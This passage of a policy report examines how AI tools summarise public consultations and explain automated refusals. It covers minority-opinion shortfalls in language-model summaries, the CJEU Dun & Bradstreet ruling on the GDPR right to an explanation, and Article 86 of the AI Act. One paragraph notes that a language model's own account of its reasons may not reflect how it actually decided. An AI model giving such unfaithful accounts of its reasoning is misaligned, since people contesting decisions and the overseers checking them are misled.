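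*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) looked directly at minority opinions. It collected opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions and had 18 language models summarise them in prose. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinion and rated how well a summary represented it. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings to score, from 0 to 1, how well any summary represented any opinion.

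They then asked 1,000 new people about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI changes their lives, and had the language models summarise all 1,000 opinions on each question. They identified minority opinions in two ways:

| Minority opinions | Shortfall on tariffs | Shortfall on AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought most Americans disagreed with them | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Opinions that software identified as unusual | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average |

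When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002. This is fairly strong evidence that the summaries represented minority opinions less well. By comparison, the best and worst of the 18 language models differed by 0.07 in their overall scores.

It is less clear that the shortfall is unfair. A short summary has to give more space to common views, and a slightly lower score does not show whether it left an opinion out or only mentioned it briefly. The scoring model is also imperfect, as its scores have a correlation of about 0.48 with people's own ratings. The minorities in this study were people with unusual opinions, who may not belong to a group such as disabled people or migrants. Consult also works differently from a model that writes a single summary, so the figures do not apply to it directly.

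*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) argues that the usual measures of summary quality do not adequately capture whose positions a summary leaves out. In *DOCKET* (2026), language models wrote comments on proposed American regulations. Sixty per cent of the claims in these comments were about procedure, compared with 16 per cent in comments by people, and claims based on personal experience almost disappeared. If more people use AI to write their consultation responses, some of what they know from experience may be lost before the responses reach a tool like Consult.

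### What readers could check

| | Deloitte's first report | Deloitte's corrected report | Consult in Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources for claims | References, some of them false | Corrected references | Counts of themes |
| Underlying material | Judgments and articles are public, but findings on the IT system also rest on code and interviews | The same | Responses are public if the respondent agreed |
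| Disclosure of AI use | None | Covers the technical work | Press release, open-source code and a published evaluation |
| Who answers for it | Deloitte as a firm | Deloitte as a firm | Scottish officials and ministers, and 11 named authors for the evaluation |

Readers could catch the errors in Deloitte's report because its false references were precise enough to check. One person can disprove a reference in minutes, and Rudge did not need the department's permission or a copy of its code. If the report had made the same statements about the law without references, he would have had much less to check. It is harder to find out who at Deloitte was responsible, because the department blacked out the names of the firm's staff in the letters it released.

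Missing arguments are harder to find because they leave no trace in the summary. Morag would notice if the summary left out her point about small businesses, but she could not tell whether three people or three hundred had made it. To find out, she would have to read the responses on the Scottish Government's *Regulation of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* (2024) page, which includes only those whose writers agreed to publication. For the water review, the commission decides whether to publish the submissions at all, according to a government answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Independent Water Commission*.

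Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, tested VoicesView, a tool with better links to the evidence. It summarises what residents said at council meetings in two American cities and links each statement to the original comment and a video of it. Among 72 residents, the share who correctly answered a question about how meetings work rose from 53 to 74 per cent after they used the tool. The share who felt that local government heard their voice rose from 28 to 46 per cent, although using the tool gave them no more influence over the council. The study did not test whether people could spot an error in a summary.

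Links like these would expose an invented quotation such as the one in Deloitte's report. As with GOV.UK Chat, they help less with omissions. VoicesView builds each summary from ten comments. Seattle had 1,292, and readers can't tell from the links what the others said. A government using Consult could publish the assigned themes beside each response that is already public. Morag could then look up her answer, see that the theme "cost to small businesses" was missing, and ask officials to add it.

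## What European law requires an explanation to say

Someone who gets a vague explanation of a refusal may need a legal right to get a better one. Several European Union laws give people some right to an explanation. Two that are especially relevant to government decisions are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data, and the AI Act of 2024. The leading judgment on the GDPR right concerns a private company, but the GDPR binds public authorities too.

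### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not afford it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

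Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to tell her more. The firm went to court, claiming the rest was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. The firm still told her nothing new, and the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided she already had enough information.

CK sued again. Vienna's administrative court saw clear signs that the firm's information was false, because it showed her to have very good credit although the actual assessment had led to the refusal. A court-appointed expert thought CK should get at least her own data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also thought the firm should list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

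In 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what an explanation has to contain, whether CK must be able to check that it is true, and what happens if it would reveal secrets. The Court of Justice answered in February 2025, more than five years after CK won her first case.

### What the Court held

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court compared translations of "meaningful" and found that some stress usefulness or relevance, others stress importance, and the English and German words can also mean "easy to understand". It decided that all these meanings apply. People have a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of its result, so that they can give their view and contest the decision.

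The firm therefore has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in plain language. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The firm must give an explanation even if the system is complex. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different data would have changed the result. If the score CK received differs from the one used against her, the firm also has to explain the difference.

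The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, so a convincing description of a calculation that the firm did not use would fail. But the Court did not hold that CK must be able to verify the explanation herself. She can check her personal data, which she has a separate right to see under the GDPR.

A data protection authority or court may be able to check more than the person affected. If a firm believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

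The right also has a limit that matters for public benefits. It is certain to apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, and an agency could argue that a caseworker decides requests like Irene's. In an earlier judgment, on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself count as the automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. It is less clear whether this covers a score that stays within one agency and only prompts a review. (Irene's own case is British, and British courts do not have to follow EU judgments made after 2020.)

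### Three explanations of one refusal

The judgment contains no checklist, but its reasoning suggests five questions to ask of any explanation. Suppose a phone company in Vienna refuses a contract to Jana, an invented customer, and could send her one of three explanations:

- The formula reads: "p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 1.2 − 0.9x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.3x₃. Your p is 0.52. We require 0.60."
- The vague paragraph reads: "Our modern scoring system takes a balanced view of each customer's circumstances. After careful assessment, your current profile unfortunately does not meet our requirements."
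- The specific account reads: "We estimated a 52 per cent chance that you would pay on time, and we require 60. We used an unpaid electricity bill from March 2024, your move last year and your permanent job. The job counted in your favour. Without the unpaid bill the estimate would have been 73 per cent, and without the recent move 65 per cent, so either change would have got you the contract."

| Question | Formula | Vague paragraph | Specific account |
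|---|---|---|---|
| Does it show which personal data the company used? | No, x₁ could be anything | No | Yes |
| Does it explain how the data led to the result? | Only to someone who knows what the symbols mean | No | Yes |
| Is it concise and intelligible? | It is only concise | It is easy to read but explains nothing | Yes |
| Does it match what the system actually did? | Yes | It is too vague to tell | Yes, if the figures come from the real model |
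| Could Jana use it to contest the refusal? | Hardly | No | Yes, for example if the bill is not hers |

Only the specific account is likely to satisfy a court. The vague paragraph would probably still make a refusal seem fairer to people, since Henning and Langenbach found that even an empty reference to "applicable regulations" had that effect.

The formula is exact, but it fails as an explanation because Jana could not use it. An expert working for her or for a court could recalculate her score from it once they knew what the symbols meant. The best letter would give the specific account and offer the formula as an annex, unless the company treated it as a secret.

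The specific account could still fail for a reason Jana cannot see. If the company's model also used her postcode, the letter would read just as well but would not describe the procedure actually applied.

A counterfactual alone might not be enough either, because the Court also said that people must be able to understand which of their data the system used. "You would have got the contract without the unpaid bill" leaves out Jana's move and her job. A SHAP chart would list all three facts but not show how changing one of them would have altered the result.

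### A second right in the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act could help people whose cases an official decides. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's online copy of the text, sets out the conditions:

- The person is subject to a decision that an organisation took on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output. The article does not require the decision to be fully automated.
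- The system is on the list in Annex III of the Act.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Annex III covers fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. It also covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, and the law firm COBALT mentions credit assessments. Article 86 excludes one group on the list, which the law firm Steptoe describes as safety components in, for example, road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity.

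The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. In a case like Irene's, it would have to say that a model flagged the request and explain why the caseworker then withheld the money. The GDPR judgment concerns only the automated part.

If an agency's caseworkers, like DWP's, did not know about the model, the agency could still try to avoid the duty by claiming that they do not decide on the basis of the model's output. The article's wording leaves room for that argument, but it would be a poor reading, because the caseworker would never have reviewed the request without the model's flag.

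Article 86 also applies only to systems that count as AI. Jana's refusal came from a logistic regression, which does not count as AI under the Commission's guidelines. She would have to rely instead on the GDPR, which has no such condition.

Other EU and national laws can restrict the Article 86 right to an explanation, which applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by BEUC, a federation of consumer organisations, concludes that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right does. A contribution from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article's practical effect may be limited because the GDPR takes precedence and the article covers only high-risk systems. This concern is fair for fully automated decisions, but the article is more valuable than the argument implies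 where an official makes the final decision.

BEUC also argues that the Court's reading of "meaningful" should apply to the AI Act. This is persuasive, because both laws use the word and both rights help people challenge decisions. BEUC goes further and wants explanations to help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, so that they can complain to a supervisory authority. The Act's text gives less support for this, because it requires an explanation of the main elements of one decision, and even a complete account of one decision would rarely show that the data were biased.

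### Whether the 2026 postponement covers Article 86

In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act and postponed many duties for high-risk systems but did not change Article 86. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July shows no amendment to the article, and the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns companies not to assume that the Omnibus extended every deadline.

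| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | Classification and main duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The same for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Latest date for public authorities' older high-risk systems to comply |

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in a consumer manual that Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) published before the Omnibus. It is less certain that anyone can use it yet. The provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so it does not apply until December 2027. An agency could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, and that Article 86 therefore does not yet cover any system.

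There are good arguments against this. The list in Annex III already exists, and lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 but did not. They justified the delay mainly by the lack of technical standards and national authorities, and an agency can tell someone why it refused a request without either.

A bigger obstacle is the provision on high-risk systems already in use before the new dates. Apart from its bans on certain practices, the Act applies to the organisations that supply or use these systems only if they significantly change the design, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, this exempts a benefits agency with an old, unchanged model from Article 86 for almost four more years. The Omnibus does not resolve the question, so a claimant who can use the GDPR should do so.

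### Who is responsible for a generated explanation

The judgment does not stop an organisation from using a language model to write the explanation, but the text has to meet the same requirements as one written by a person.

A language model could probably have written Jana's specific account if the company had supplied the figures and checked the result against them. Without that check, some letters would fail to describe the principles actually applied, because even the best model tested by Van den Bulck and colleagues sometimes reversed the influence of a fact. If the language model also made the decision, the company could not simply pass on the model's own account of its reasons, because that account may not reflect how the model reached the decision.

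If an explanation is wrong, the organisation that had to provide it is the obvious one to hold responsible. Under the GDPR, that is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, it is the organisation that uses the AI system. The Court did not consider generated text, but if a complex scoring system does not excuse a controller from explaining, an unreliable writing tool should not either. The organisation might recover some of its costs from the tool's supplier under their contract, but it would still owe the customer an explanation.

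The GDPR also gives people a right to compensation, but Jana would have to show that the breach had harmed her. She would have an argument if a false explanation led her to spend months disputing the wrong bill, but she would probably have little to claim if she noticed the error at once and got the contract. The AI Act requires member states to set penalties for any breach, so the consequences of a wrong Article 86 explanation may differ between countries.

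Regulators can act without waiting for people to sue. Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers to make its members aware of people's right to information about credit scoring. BEUC wants EU guidelines on Article 86 that would encourage organisations to explain decisions without being asked, and to give reasons if they refuse a request for an explanation.

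### Errors that no single letter can show

Suppose the phone company refuses 10,000 people because of unpaid bills, but sometimes the bill belongs to someone else with the same name. This mistake affects 160 of the 2,000 people with common surnames (8 per cent) and 80 of the other 8,000 (1 per cent). Every letter accurately states that the system counted an unpaid bill. If one in ten of the people wrongly refused complains, the company corrects 24 files and may treat each as an isolated mistake. The other 216 people still have no contract, and nobody has noticed that the error is eight times as common among people with common surnames.

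An auditor with all 10,000 files could find the pattern in an afternoon. Similarly, the Vienna court's expert wanted CK to see a year of other people's scores because a single result cannot show whether a firm applies its rule consistently. Under the judgment, the authority or court would see such data first and decide what to pass on to her, but only if somebody brought a case.

Under the amended AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request documents about a system from the authority that supervises it, which must obtain them from the supplier or user if necessary. The Omnibus lets organisations process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to detect bias if other data would not be enough and they meet strict safeguards. It states that this permission does not oblige organisations that only use a high-risk system to look for bias.
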